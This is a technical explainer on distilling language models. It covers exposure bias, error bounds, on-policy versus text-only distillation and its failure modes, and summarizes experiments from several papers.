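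The worst case does occur in some problems. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that Ross and Bagnell found one with only three possible states. But the bound is only an upper limit, and it is loose for long responses. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 tokens, it allows all 1,000 tokens to be bad.

Imitation-learning researchers distinguish offline methods, which use recorded demonstrations, from online methods, in which the expert comments on situations the learner has reached. Text-only distillation is offline and on-policy distillation is online. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter, which is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They show that when this parameter is small, the classic online algorithm's error grows in proportion to sequence length rather than quadratically, because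 the learner can be taught how the expert would recover. For language models, this relies on the teacher giving good advice on text it would not have written, and *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) reports that a teacher's strong performance on its own text doesn't guarantee this.

### How far apart whole responses can be

The quadratic bound applies to accumulated cost, not to the difference between the student's and teacher's distributions of whole responses, which grows much more slowly.

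The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities is a sum over tokens. Averaging over the teacher's responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(y)\,\|\,p_S(y)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{c_t\sim p_T}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid c_t)\big)\Big]$$

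This is an equality, and every prefix on the right-hand side comes from the teacher. If the forward KL averages 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens, the forward KL between whole responses is exactly 1, with no extra term for drift. Minimising the loss on the teacher's text therefore also minimises the forward KL between the responses the two models write alone.

A similar result holds for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of responses. The argument uses a response whose first $k$ tokens come from the teacher and the rest from the student. Increasing $k by one changes which model writes a single token, and the prefix before that token comes from the teacher. This changes the distribution of responses by no more than the average total variation between the two models' next-token probabilities at that position, say $\epsilon$. After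 $H$ such changes, the teacher has written the whole response, so the total variation between the student's responses and the teacher's is at most $\epsilon H$, and never more than 1.

Total variation limits how much the teacher and student can differ in how often they do anything that shows up in a response. If the forward KL between whole responses is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality puts the total variation at no more than $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$. Then if the teacher hedges in 30 per cent of its answers to the training prompts, the student hedges in 20 to 40 per cent. Real students rarely match their teachers this closely over long responses, so the guarantee is often too weak to be useful. A large total variation is not necessarily a problem, since two models can word every answer differently and still agree on the substance.

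The quadratic term comes from adding up the mismatch along the student's own prefixes. By position $t$, the distribution of the student's prefixes can differ from the teacher's by up to $\epsilon(t-1)$ in total variation, so the average mismatch there can be as high as $\epsilon t$. The total over all $H$ positions is at most $\epsilon H(H+1)/2$.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) wrongly claims that the total variation between whole responses grows quadratically with length. Its proof correctly bounds the total variation by a sum of one-step mismatches on the student's prefixes. Each mismatch can be as large as 1, so the bound over $H$ steps is $H$, and nothing in the proof produces $\epsilon H^2$. Using the teacher's prefixes instead, along with the paper's own assumption about training error, gives $\epsilon H$. The quadratic rate is therefore valid but loose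 as an upper bound. However, a later part of the appendix uses it as a lower bound, which is impossible for long responses. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, $\epsilon H^2$ is 1,000, but total variation cannot exceed 1.

### When length stops mattering

Foster and colleagues showed that offline imitation can do much better than the classic analysis suggests if the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, as language models do. Let $n$ be the number of recorded responses, $\Pi$ the set of students that training could produce, and $R$ the largest total reward a response can earn. If the teacher is deterministic, the student's expected shortfall in reward is, ignoring constants, at most

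$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

The formula does not include the response length, $H$, directly. For a task with a single right-or-wrong score at the end, such as a mathematics problem, $R$ is 1, and longer solutions don't require more examples than shorter ones. If every token earns its own reward, $R$ equals $H$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to length rather than to its square.

The result assumes that the set $\Pi$ contains a student identical to the teacher, that training finds the student with the lowest loss, and that the number of candidate students does not grow with the length of the response. The last assumption is reasonable for a language model, which uses the same weights at every position. With a separate network for each position, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with length and the quadratic dependence would return.

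The improvement comes from judging whole responses. The older analysis limits the error per token to about $\log|\Pi|/n$, then multiplies by the length to cover the whole response. Foster and colleagues show that with the logarithmic loss, the same quantity already limits the error on the whole response. Longer responses contain more evidence, so the same number of them gives a lower error per token. In the table above, the error rate stayed at 0.001 while responses grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. If it had fallen to 0.0001, the student that never recovers would write 3,679 bad tokens out of 10,000, the same 37 per cent share as at 1,000 tokens.

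Language models usually sample their text, and the guarantee is weaker for a teacher that makes random choices.

| Teacher | Reward | Responses needed for a fixed shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One score per response | Independent of length |
| Deterministic | A score for every token | Proportional to length |
| Random | One score per response | Independent of length |
| Random | A score for every token | Proportional to length squared, in the worst case |

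A condition similar to recoverability brings the last case back to linear growth. Foster and colleagues also prove that online imitation can't improve on these rates in general without further assumptions about the set of students. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, students did no worse as the task got longer. The results for small language models were similar but less clear-cut.

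### Limited students and noisy teachers

A small student usually can't represent its teacher exactly, which breaks the most important of these assumptions. Statisticians call such a student misspecified. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, a misspecified student trained by next-token prediction can have an error that exceeds that of the best student in the set by a factor proportional to the length of the response. The paper also concludes that no efficient change to the training objective is likely to reduce this worst-case gap much.

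An invented example shows how the logarithmic loss can favour the wrong student. Suppose one in every 1,000 teacher responses is in Welsh, and each response is 1,000 tokens long. Student A matches the teacher perfectly except in Welsh, where its log-probability is lower than the teacher's by 1 per token. Its forward KL over whole responses is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Student B has a forward KL of 0.0009 per token everywhere, including in Welsh, for a total of 0.9. B has the lower loss, but its total variation from the teacher is about 0.5 if its errors are spread evenly over many tokens, while A's is at most 0.001.

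It is an open question whether an online learner could escape this barrier. The paper also expresses doubt that its measure of misspecification is meaningful for training language models. Online access doesn't help if the student lacks information that the teacher uses. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study simulated robots whose teacher knows the exact state of the simulation, while the student sees only recent observations. When the robot's movements are partly random, distillation can leave an error that more data will not remove.

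Misspecification can't easily explain why on-policy distillation so often beats offline training when teacher and student have the same architecture. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on noisy teachers. In the paper's model, the teacher follows an ideal policy most of the time, but at each step it has probability $\eta$ of drawing from a noise distribution instead. The student aims to do as well as the ideal policy.

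Learning this offline can require a number of responses proportional to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate and $H$ is the response length in tokens. Few long responses are free of stray tokens, and once one appears in the teacher's text, the rest of the response follows a prefix that the ideal policy might never have produced. With 1 per cent noise, the factor is about 24,000 for responses of 1,000 tokens and about 550 million for 2,000. Online, the number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of the length, so doubling the length multiplies this bound by four. The student writes the prefixes itself, so a stray token in the teacher's advice at one position never enters the prefix for later positions.

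Both results assume that the ideal policy is in the set of possible students and that the learner knows how much noise there is and what it looks like. The exponential growth appears once the noise level reaches about $1/H$, or roughly one stray token per response. If the noise is unknown, Sriraman and colleagues still give an efficient online method, provided that the ideal policy is deterministic and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one token. They tested their approach on modular addition and on school mathematics problems, where they made the teacher noisy by sampling at temperature 4. Online training did far better than offline training when the teacher was noisy and about as well when it was clean.

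This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem. Offline training can still teach a student to imitate the noisy teacher, including its stray tokens, but recovering the better policy behind the noise becomes harder. A student that reproduces its teacher's mistakes at the same rate has failed in Sriraman and colleagues' model, but it has learned successfully if the question is how much of the teacher's behaviour it acquires.

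Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, question how large the gap between offline and online training is. They used reinforcement learning to train specialist teachers from a single checkpoint, then distilled them into a student that started from the same checkpoint. They repeated this for four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tuned each method's learning rate separately. Text-only, logit and on-policy distillation reached nearly the same accuracy, but on-policy distillation took 14.8 times as many GPU-hours as text-only distillation in one setting and 23.1 times in the other.

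Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation. They tuned both methods and trained the text-only students on only the teacher's successful responses. The on-policy advantage shrank in all four. Tuning matters here because, in their main experiments, learning rate alone changed the text-only student's validation score by up to 11.3 points.

These conditions are close to those in which offline training should, in theory, do well. A student with its teachers' architecture and starting weights can probably come close to matching the teachers, most of the benchmarks give one score per response, and discarding failed responses removes some of the teachers' noise. Students with equal accuracy can also behave differently. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, text-only distillation lowered scores outside the teachers' fields by 2 to 3 points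 on average, while on-policy distillation changed them by less than a point. When the teachers were larger than the student, text-only students still acquired most of the teachers' gains but lost more elsewhere, while on-policy students acquired less.

### Measuring drift in language models

Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's fit, can't detect drift because the student never has to continue its own writing. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on existing text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) showed that errors accumulate during generation in ways that perplexity misses, and linked this accumulation to poor text. An earlier paper, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), found that writing alone reduced quality only to a limited extent, and that the reduction did not grow with the length of the prefix. It attributed this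 to language models' tendency to recover when a prefix goes wrong.

Recent work often uses a measure that Arora and colleagues proposed. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTILLLENS*, give it in a form suited to distillation. Let $A_S(l)$ be the forward KL added up over the first $l$ tokens on prefixes the student wrote, and $A_T(l)$ the same sum on prefixes the teacher wrote. The excess accumulated error is

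$$\frac{A_S(l) - A_T(l)}{A_T(l)}\times 100\%$$

If the forward KL averages 0.10 per token on teacher prefixes and 0.14 on student prefixes, the excess is 40 per cent. The excess stays the same at every length as long as those averages hold, and rises only if the student's text becomes harder for the student to continue as it gets longer. Dhakal and colleagues found a lower excess in students they had also trained to match the teacher's internal layers, even though the training used no student-written text.

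Dividing by $A_T(l)$ matters because any running total grows with length. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports a widening gap between the two totals for a student that handles images and text, measured on 1,000 held-out examples with responses longer than 100 tokens. With the averages above, the gap would widen from 4 at 100 tokens to 40 at 1,000, even though the student would be no worse at the end than at the start. A widening gap therefore confirms that exposure bias exists, but doesn't show that it compounds.

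Wang, Yan and colleagues studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with much larger teachers. They gave the student either its own text or the teacher's as a prefix and measured how much its next-token probabilities differed between the two. The difference grew as the prefixes got longer, which they interpret as accumulating error. But two different answers to the same question also diverge as they get longer, so even a flawless model would give different probabilities after each. The difference in the teacher's own probabilities grew in the same way. A better test is to compare teacher and student on the same prefix, as the excess accumulated error does.

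### Why adding sampled tokens can reduce drift

Training on full output probabilities can leave a student more prone to drift than training on sampled tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit of mixing the two losses to lower exposure bias, which they measure as the student's average mismatch on its own prefixes minus its average mismatch on teacher prefixes. Mixing the losses worsened the fit on teacher prefixes in their Qwen, Llama and Gemma students, but the reduction in exposure bias outweighed this.

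Their explanation divides the positions in a response into bridges and gardens. At a bridge, the next token has to be exactly right, as when a plus sign in a derivation must not become a minus. In a garden, several tokens would do equally well, such as "excellent" or "great" in a compliment. To make the distinction precise, they imagine forcing the token $v$ after the prefix $c$ and letting the teacher write everything else. The sensitivity $\kappa(v\mid c)$ is the resulting rise in the student's average mismatch, divided by how often the prefix occurs. Bridges are the prefixes where the sensitivities add up to a large total. Wang and colleagues then prove that

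$$\text{exposure bias} \le \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_T}\Big[\sum_v \kappa(v\mid c)\,\big|p_S(v\mid c)-p_T(v\mid c)\big| + C\Big(\sum_v\big|p_S(v\mid c)-p_T(v\mid c)\big|\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $C$ is a constant. The same error in probability therefore counts for more at a bridge than in a garden. The proof requires a bounded loss, probabilities that stay away from zero, and student prefixes that are not vastly more common than they would be in the teacher's text.

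A student with limited capacity, trained on the teacher's full probabilities, tends to spread its own probabilities too widely. Where a wrong token would ruin the answer, this leaves too much probability on wrong tokens. Training on sampled tokens makes the student more certain instead, which helps in those places but reduces variety where many tokens would be acceptable.

Computing the sensitivities exactly is impractical for a real language model, so Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial dialogue, mathematics and code with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. The teacher was a script, and the students were two-layer networks. The bridge column below gives the size of the sensitivity-weighted errors in the most sensitive fifth of positions, and the garden column gives it for the least sensitive fifth.

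| Domain | Training signal | Error at bridges | Error in gardens | Exposure bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Sampled tokens | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.064 |
| | Full probabilities | 0.301 | 0.005 | 0.175 |
| | Both | | | 0.047 |
| Mathematics | Sampled tokens | 0.127 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| | Full probabilities | 0.348 | 0.019 | 0.148 |
| | Both | | | 0.026 |
| Code | Sampled tokens | 0.255 | 0.062 | 0.028 |
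| | Full probabilities | 0.325 | 0.037 | 0.082 |
| | Both | | | 0.028 |

Consistent with the account, sampled tokens did better at bridges and full probabilities did better in gardens. The case for mixing the two is weaker than the case for using sampled tokens at all. Sampled tokens alone cut exposure bias by 63 to 79 per cent compared with full probabilities, and adding full probabilities made no real difference in code. In mathematics, the researchers chose the mixing weight by measuring exposure bias on validation data, which favours the mixture.

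Wang and colleagues also prove that some mixture of full probabilities and sampled tokens has a smaller bound on exposure bias than either signal alone. But their proof assumes much of what it is meant to explain, namely that a student trained on full probabilities gives too little probability to the sampled token, and that one trained on sampled tokens keeps some error. A student that could match the full probabilities exactly would have no exposure bias, and mixing could only make it worse.

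On real models, part of the benefit seems to come from changing how spread out the student's probabilities are in general. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 51.9 on four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks when trained on full probabilities, and 55.2 with the best mixture of full probabilities and sampled tokens. A uniform entropy penalty with no sampled tokens reached 54.5. It still mattered where each signal was applied, since giving sampled tokens more weight where the teacher was confident scored 53.8, while giving them more weight where it was less confident scored 51.8.

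If mixing works by reducing exposure bias, it should help less when the student already trains on some of its own text. Wang and colleagues found that it does. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, mixing raised the average score by 3.0 points when all the training text came from the teacher, but by only 0.4 when some of it came from the student. The gains also shrank for two students trained to write code, from 1.9 to 0.3 points for one and from 1.2 to 0.7 for the other.

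## What changes when the teacher grades the student's own text?

In on-policy distillation, if the student writes that 17 × 24 is 418, the teacher grades that error and everything the student writes after it. This can pass on a skill in very few updates if the teacher is suitable, but otherwise the student stops improving early or even gets worse, partly because the teacher has to grade text it would rarely have written.

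### The algorithm

Thinking Machines implements the method as a small change to a reinforcement-learning program. Each round has four steps:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the software records the log-probability of every token the student draws.
2. The teacher reads each response and returns the log-probability it would have given to each of those tokens.
3. The software subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's, which gives every token a grade.
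4. A reinforcement-learning update adjusts the student's weights, using the grades as rewards.

The updated student then answers a new batch, so the prefixes change as the student changes. The teacher processes a whole response in one pass, which is much faster than generating text token by token. Because each token has its own grade, training can use unfinished responses.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" and the student works from left to right, writing "2 + 3 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20". The correct answer is 14. The table gives invented probabilities and treats each piece of the answer as one token.

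| Piece | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| "+ 3" | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| "= 5" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| "5 × 4" | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| "= 20" | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.02 |

The teacher nearly always starts with the multiplication, so the opening "2" gets a large penalty. After "5 × 4", the natural continuation is "20", which gets a slightly positive grade even though it is the wrong answer to the question. Reinforcement learning with an answer key would give the whole response a single bad score, without showing where it went wrong. If the student opens another attempt with "3", and it gave that token a probability of 0.35 while the teacher gave it 0.95, the grade is +1.00.

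Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real response to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model, heavily penalized tokens that began the phrases that led the student to the mistake, but did not penalize the wrong final answer.

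### Why the usual version ignores later tokens

The usual update for a token uses only that token's own grade. This works well in the arithmetic example, because almost the whole penalty falls on the token that caused the error. It works less well when a harmless-looking token leads to later mistakes. Suppose the teacher and student are equally likely to begin a counting problem by listing cases, but the student tends to skip some. The tokens that begin the list get a grade of zero, and only the tokens where the student skips a case get penalties. A method that added later grades to earlier ones would also discourage the student from listing cases until it could do so properly.

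*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how much an update can vary with and without the shortcut. An update adds up one term per token. With the shortcut, each term uses only that token's grade. If grades and gradients are bounded, the sum over a response of $H$ tokens then grows at most in proportion to $H$, and its variance at most in proportion to $H^2$. If each term also includes all later grades, its size can grow with $H$ too, and the worst-case variance grows in proportion to $H^4$. Doubling the length can then multiply the variance by 16 instead of 4.

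These are upper limits, but a toy experiment by Fu and colleagues showed the same tendency. Giving later grades more weight made updates noisier, and with full weight the learner drifted instead of moving reliably towards its target. The shortcut biases the updates, which no longer follow the gradient of the reverse KL between whole responses.

### How well it passes on reasoning ability

The best-known result is from Yang, Li and colleagues' *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). They took an 8-billion-parameter student already trained on teachers' answers and trained it further on mathematics and programming prompts, using either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. The scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, are averages over 64 attempts at each problem.

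| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning and used a tenth of the computing time. Yang and colleagues also argue that it let the student solve a wider range of problems. They cite the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, which rose from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent for 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 per cent for 2025. Reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. Each set has only 30 problems, so each rise amounts to one extra problem.

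The comparison assumes a strong teacher is already available, and a developer without one would have to train it first. It also lacks a group that continued with text-only distillation. The gain over reinforcement learning could therefore come from the teacher's feedback on every token, regardless of whether the student or the teacher wrote the text.

In a Thinking Machines experiment, a student scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, and 70 per cent after about 150 further updates with on-policy distillation. The company extrapolated from the earlier training and estimated that text-only distillation would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70 per cent. By that estimate, on-policy distillation would take a ninth of the computation of text-only distillation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher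 had to write them.

Those ratios depend on the text-only trend continuing over a fivefold increase in data. Xie and colleagues, however, found that text-only distillation took far less computing. Part of the difference may come from the student Thinking Machines started with, which already needed much more text to gain each further point. Thinking Machines also measured computing differently, by counting arithmetic operations, which don't reflect how slowly a model generates text.

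In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as a teacher to grade text written by a fresh copy of the base model. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 updates to reach its final level, and the student matched it in fewer than 10. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good strategy, and the student could skip that search.

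The student also came close to the teacher's AIME 2024 score after training on 5,120 graded attempts at a single calculus problem. Its improvement on other kinds of problem must have come from generalisation. This was probably easier because the teacher was a retrained copy of the student, so the two differed by only a limited amount of training.

### Restoring an assistant with its earlier self as teacher

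Thinking Machines also tested whether on-policy distillation could restore lost behaviour. It trained Qwen3-8B, which already worked as an assistant, on internal company documents. The model learned about the company but became worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, with general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
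|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The student regained four of the six points it had lost on instruction following. Its score on the documents also rose, even though its teacher did not know their contents. The teacher graded only answers to chat prompts, so the grades did not directly train the student's answers to questions about the company. The experiment started from the milder loss, so it does not show whether the same treatment would work on the model that had dropped to 45 per cent.

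The chat text in the mixture came from the original Qwen3-8B, so the model was already learning from its earlier version through text alone. That slowed the decline in instruction following, but no proportion of chat text kept the original score. Even a model trained only on its own samples got worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on it shifts the model a little. The samples then no longer match what the model would write, and the errors accumulate. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new text while the teacher stays fixed, so later grades can correct earlier deviations. The experiment didn't include a second round of text-only distillation after the document training, which would have been a more direct comparison.

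### Grading text the teacher would not have written

Researchers often test how well a teacher can continue from a student's prefix by cutting off the student's response and letting the teacher finish it. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters solved 73.8 per cent of the mathematics problems in a test set, and a teacher with 4 billion solved 85.8 per cent. The teacher reached the right answer less often as the student's prefix got longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, ran the test on student responses of more than 16,000 tokens. Letting the teacher take over after 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 37 percentage points, but letting it take over after 16,000 raised accuracy by 2 points. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline in the teacher's accuracy on responses that the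 student eventually got wrong.

Some of this decline is inevitable, because a teacher that takes over near the end of a wrong answer can change little, however good its judgement. Training on different parts of the response gives better evidence. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that grading only the first 30 per cent of a student's tokens worked about as well as grading all of them, while grading only the last 30 per cent taught the student very little.

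Response length also affects how well training works. Li and colleagues trained students with limits between 500 and 15,000 tokens per response, and limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. At 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages. The student's probabilities spread out first at the ends of responses, then at progressively earlier positions.

In *ADWIN*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's probabilities become more spread out later in a student's response. They call this a reversed exposure bias, because the teacher is reading unfamiliar prefixes instead of the student. They also measured the share of responses in which every token so far was among the teacher's top choices, and report that it falls quickly. That share cannot rise as a response gets longer, so the spreading probabilities are stronger evidence of this bias.

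A student can get good grades for bad text when it repeats itself. Fu and colleagues found students stuck repeating the same passage while the teacher continued to give the repeated tokens high probabilities. If the token that starts a loop gets a grade of −8 and the next 4,000 tokens get grades near zero, the average grade is about −0.002, which looks like almost perfect agreement. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always corresponds to behaviour that has a high probability under the teacher. That is true of the total over a whole response, which includes the full −8, but a low average per token doesn't rule out a useless response.

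A grade like this misleads a developer who wants correct answers, but it may still accurately measure the teacher's behaviour, since a teacher that has just read a page of repetition may well repeat it too. On-policy distillation can therefore pass on the teacher's reactions to situations that never occur in the teacher's own text, including unwanted ones.

Several remedies keep the training closer to text the teacher can judge:

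- Liang and colleagues grade only an early window of each response and adjust its length during training. This cut computation by up to 4.1 times, with similar or better accuracy.
- *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) has the student write only the current step of a long task, after earlier steps from the teacher. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, this raised a student's AIME 2024 score from 28.3 to 36.7 compared with letting the student write everything. On search tasks, where the teacher coped well with the student's earlier steps, the two approaches performed about equally.
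- *Meet Students Where They Are* trains the teacher first, using reinforcement learning to make it better at reaching correct answers from the student's prefixes.

Some bad grades arise simply because the teacher and student split the same text into different tokens or use different markers to end a response. The teacher then gives a low probability to a good token. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, sampled-token grading raised a student's average mathematics score from 28.2 to 36.4, against the teacher's 56.0. Comparing the two models over the teacher's most likely tokens, instead of only the sampled one, raised it to 41.7 with the problematic markers still included. Sampled-token grading reached 40.7 when the grading left out those markers, so much of its apparent weakness in this case was a formatting problem.

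### Which teachers a student can learn from

A higher-scoring teacher doesn't reliably produce a better student. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) reports that standard on-policy distillation made a Gemma 4 model substantially worse at mathematics, programming and science. Li and colleagues identify two conditions for success: the teacher must reason similarly to the student, and it must have abilities that the student's earlier training did not offer.

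To test the first condition, they gave a Qwen3 base model two teachers with broadly similar scores, an assistant and a larger base model trained with reinforcement learning. The second teacher initially shared more of its most likely next tokens with the student, and it produced a better student. This overlap rose during both runs and eventually became similar, but the difference in performance remained.

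For the second condition, Li and colleagues used two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. The larger model scored higher but taught the smaller one little. It became a much better teacher after further reinforcement learning. They conclude that a larger model can outscore a smaller one from the same training recipe without having much new to teach it.

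In their most revealing experiment, they took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and used its earlier version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from that training. Using the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher had the same effect, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student had before distillation. So the student moved towards its teacher's way of reasoning, whether or not that helped it solve problems. Qwen3-8B's developers relied on the same effect to restore its assistant behaviour, using a teacher that still behaved the way they wanted.

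In successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's 16 most likely tokens rose from about 72 to 91 per cent, and training on only the shared tokens worked nearly as well as the full method. In failed runs, the overlap barely changed. Yet in one failed run, correct responses still tended to get higher average grades than incorrect ones, about as reliably as they did from a successful teacher. Grades can therefore distinguish good answers from bad ones and still fail to produce useful updates.

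Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, examine what those updates do. They measure how much probability the student gives to the smallest set of tokens that holds 90 per cent of the teacher's probability. Students generally moved closer to the teacher where this coverage was high, but improved little or moved further away where it was low, partly because the teacher seldom grades tokens that the student almost never writes. Using forward KL at prefixes with low coverage raised average mathematics scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

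They also found that updates interfere with one another. When an update included only one position, the graded token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its grade. In ordinary training, where many positions update the same weights, it did so only about half the time. In one batch, a marker that ended the student's response got a grade of −22.5 and accounted for 32 per cent of the influence that 200 positions had on one another. The penalty made the student less likely to stop in its usual way, but did not show it the marker the teacher would have used. With continued training, such mismatches led to long, repetitive responses on which the two models appeared to agree.

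### When the learning signal fades

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss in seven pairings of teacher and student over 200 updates. The loss is an approximate reverse KL per token on the student's text. Two of the teachers were the student itself after further reinforcement learning, and the other five were larger models.

| Student and task | Teacher | Loss at start | Lowest loss | Accuracy gap closed |
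|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, programming | Itself after reinforcement learning | 0.120 | 0.001 | 77% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 0.136 | 0.081 | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 0.263 | 0.092 | 48% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.099 | 0.069 | 14% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, mathematics | Itself after reinforcement learning | 0.455 | 0.017 | 71% |
| | Skywork 7B | 0.210 | 0.131 | 20% |
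| | DeepSeek 7B | 0.136 | 0.089 | 16% |

By the end of training, the loss had fallen by an average of 96.2 per cent with the two retrained teachers and 25.1 per cent with the larger ones. A student could do well even when its loss stalled. The student of the retrained Qwen3-4B gained 22.8 percentage points in accuracy, the most in the table, but closed less than half the gap to its teacher.

To explain the stalls, Zhao and colleagues treat training as a continuous process with very small steps. If $L$ is the loss and $t$ is training time, then

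$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\lVert g\rVert^2(1+\alpha)$$

where $g$ is the gradient on the prefixes the student currently writes. The quantity $\alpha$ is positive if the resulting change in the student's prefixes helps to reduce the loss, and negative if it works against that. The loss can stop falling for two reasons: $g$ becomes very small, or $\alpha$ approaches −1 or goes below it. In the training logs for three of the larger teachers, the squared gradient relative to the remaining loss fell about tenfold while more than 60 per cent of the loss remained. Zhao and colleagues call this a premature collapse of the learning signal.

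The measurement doesn't explain why the gradient weakens, and it includes noise from small batches. A more careful estimate of $g$ also fell in the mathematics runs but stayed roughly level for most of the programming run with Qwen3-14B. Li and colleagues suggest that large grades at different positions may cancel out when combined into an update, though they have not tested this. The student may also be unable to get much closer to a larger model.

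Training the student on the teacher's text first is a common remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. It clearly helped in Li and colleagues' experiment, which first trained a base model on 200,000 teacher responses, although the comparison student had no equivalent extra training. It didn't help when Zhao and colleagues tried it with two students that had already learned to answer questions. One scored 40.2 per cent with the extra stage and 42.7 per cent without it, and the other scored about the same either way.

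Zhao and colleagues also prove that on-policy distillation can remove most of the loss if the teacher's weights are close to the student's and differ mainly in directions that strongly affect the output. The two retrained teachers had weights close to their students', differing by 0.03 and 0.5 per cent. The retrained DeepSeek model began with the largest loss of all seven teachers, but its student came much closer to matching it than any student did with a larger teacher, so similar outputs at the start were not what set the retrained teachers apart.

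## Which of the teacher's rare habits does on-policy grading pass on?

When a student writes its own training text, the teacher grades only what the student writes. If the teacher has a habit that the student lacks, such as ending one list in five too early, the student seldom shows it, so the teacher seldom grades it. Reverse KL therefore passes such habits on slowly, even when they appear in most of the teacher's answers, while forward KL on the same student-written text passes them on quickly.

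*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that reverse KL is mode-seeking and ignores teacher modes the student does not visit. This explains where a student ends up if it is too small to match its teacher. But a student that can match its teacher minimizes the loss only by matching it, whichever direction of KL is used, so the direction affects how fast the student reaches that match.

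### How fast a rare token moves

Suppose the student draws token $a$ after some prefix and gets the grade $r(a) = \log p_T(a) - \log p_S(a)$. The update changes the log-probability of $a$ in proportion to this grade, and the derivative of $\log p_S(a)$ with respect to the logit $z_v$ is $\mathbf{1}[a=v] - p_S(v)$. Averaging over the student's draws gives the expected change in the logit of any token $v$:

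$$\Delta z_v = \eta\sum_a p_S(a)\,r(a)\big(\mathbf{1}[a=v]-p_S(v)\big) = \eta\,p_S(v)\big(r(v)-\bar r\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar r$ is the student's average grade at that prefix. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) gets the same result by differentiating the full-vocabulary reverse KL. Each token's logit changes in proportion to the student's own probability of that token. Under forward KL the change is $\eta\,(p_T(v)-p_S(v))$, which is not multiplied by the student's probability.

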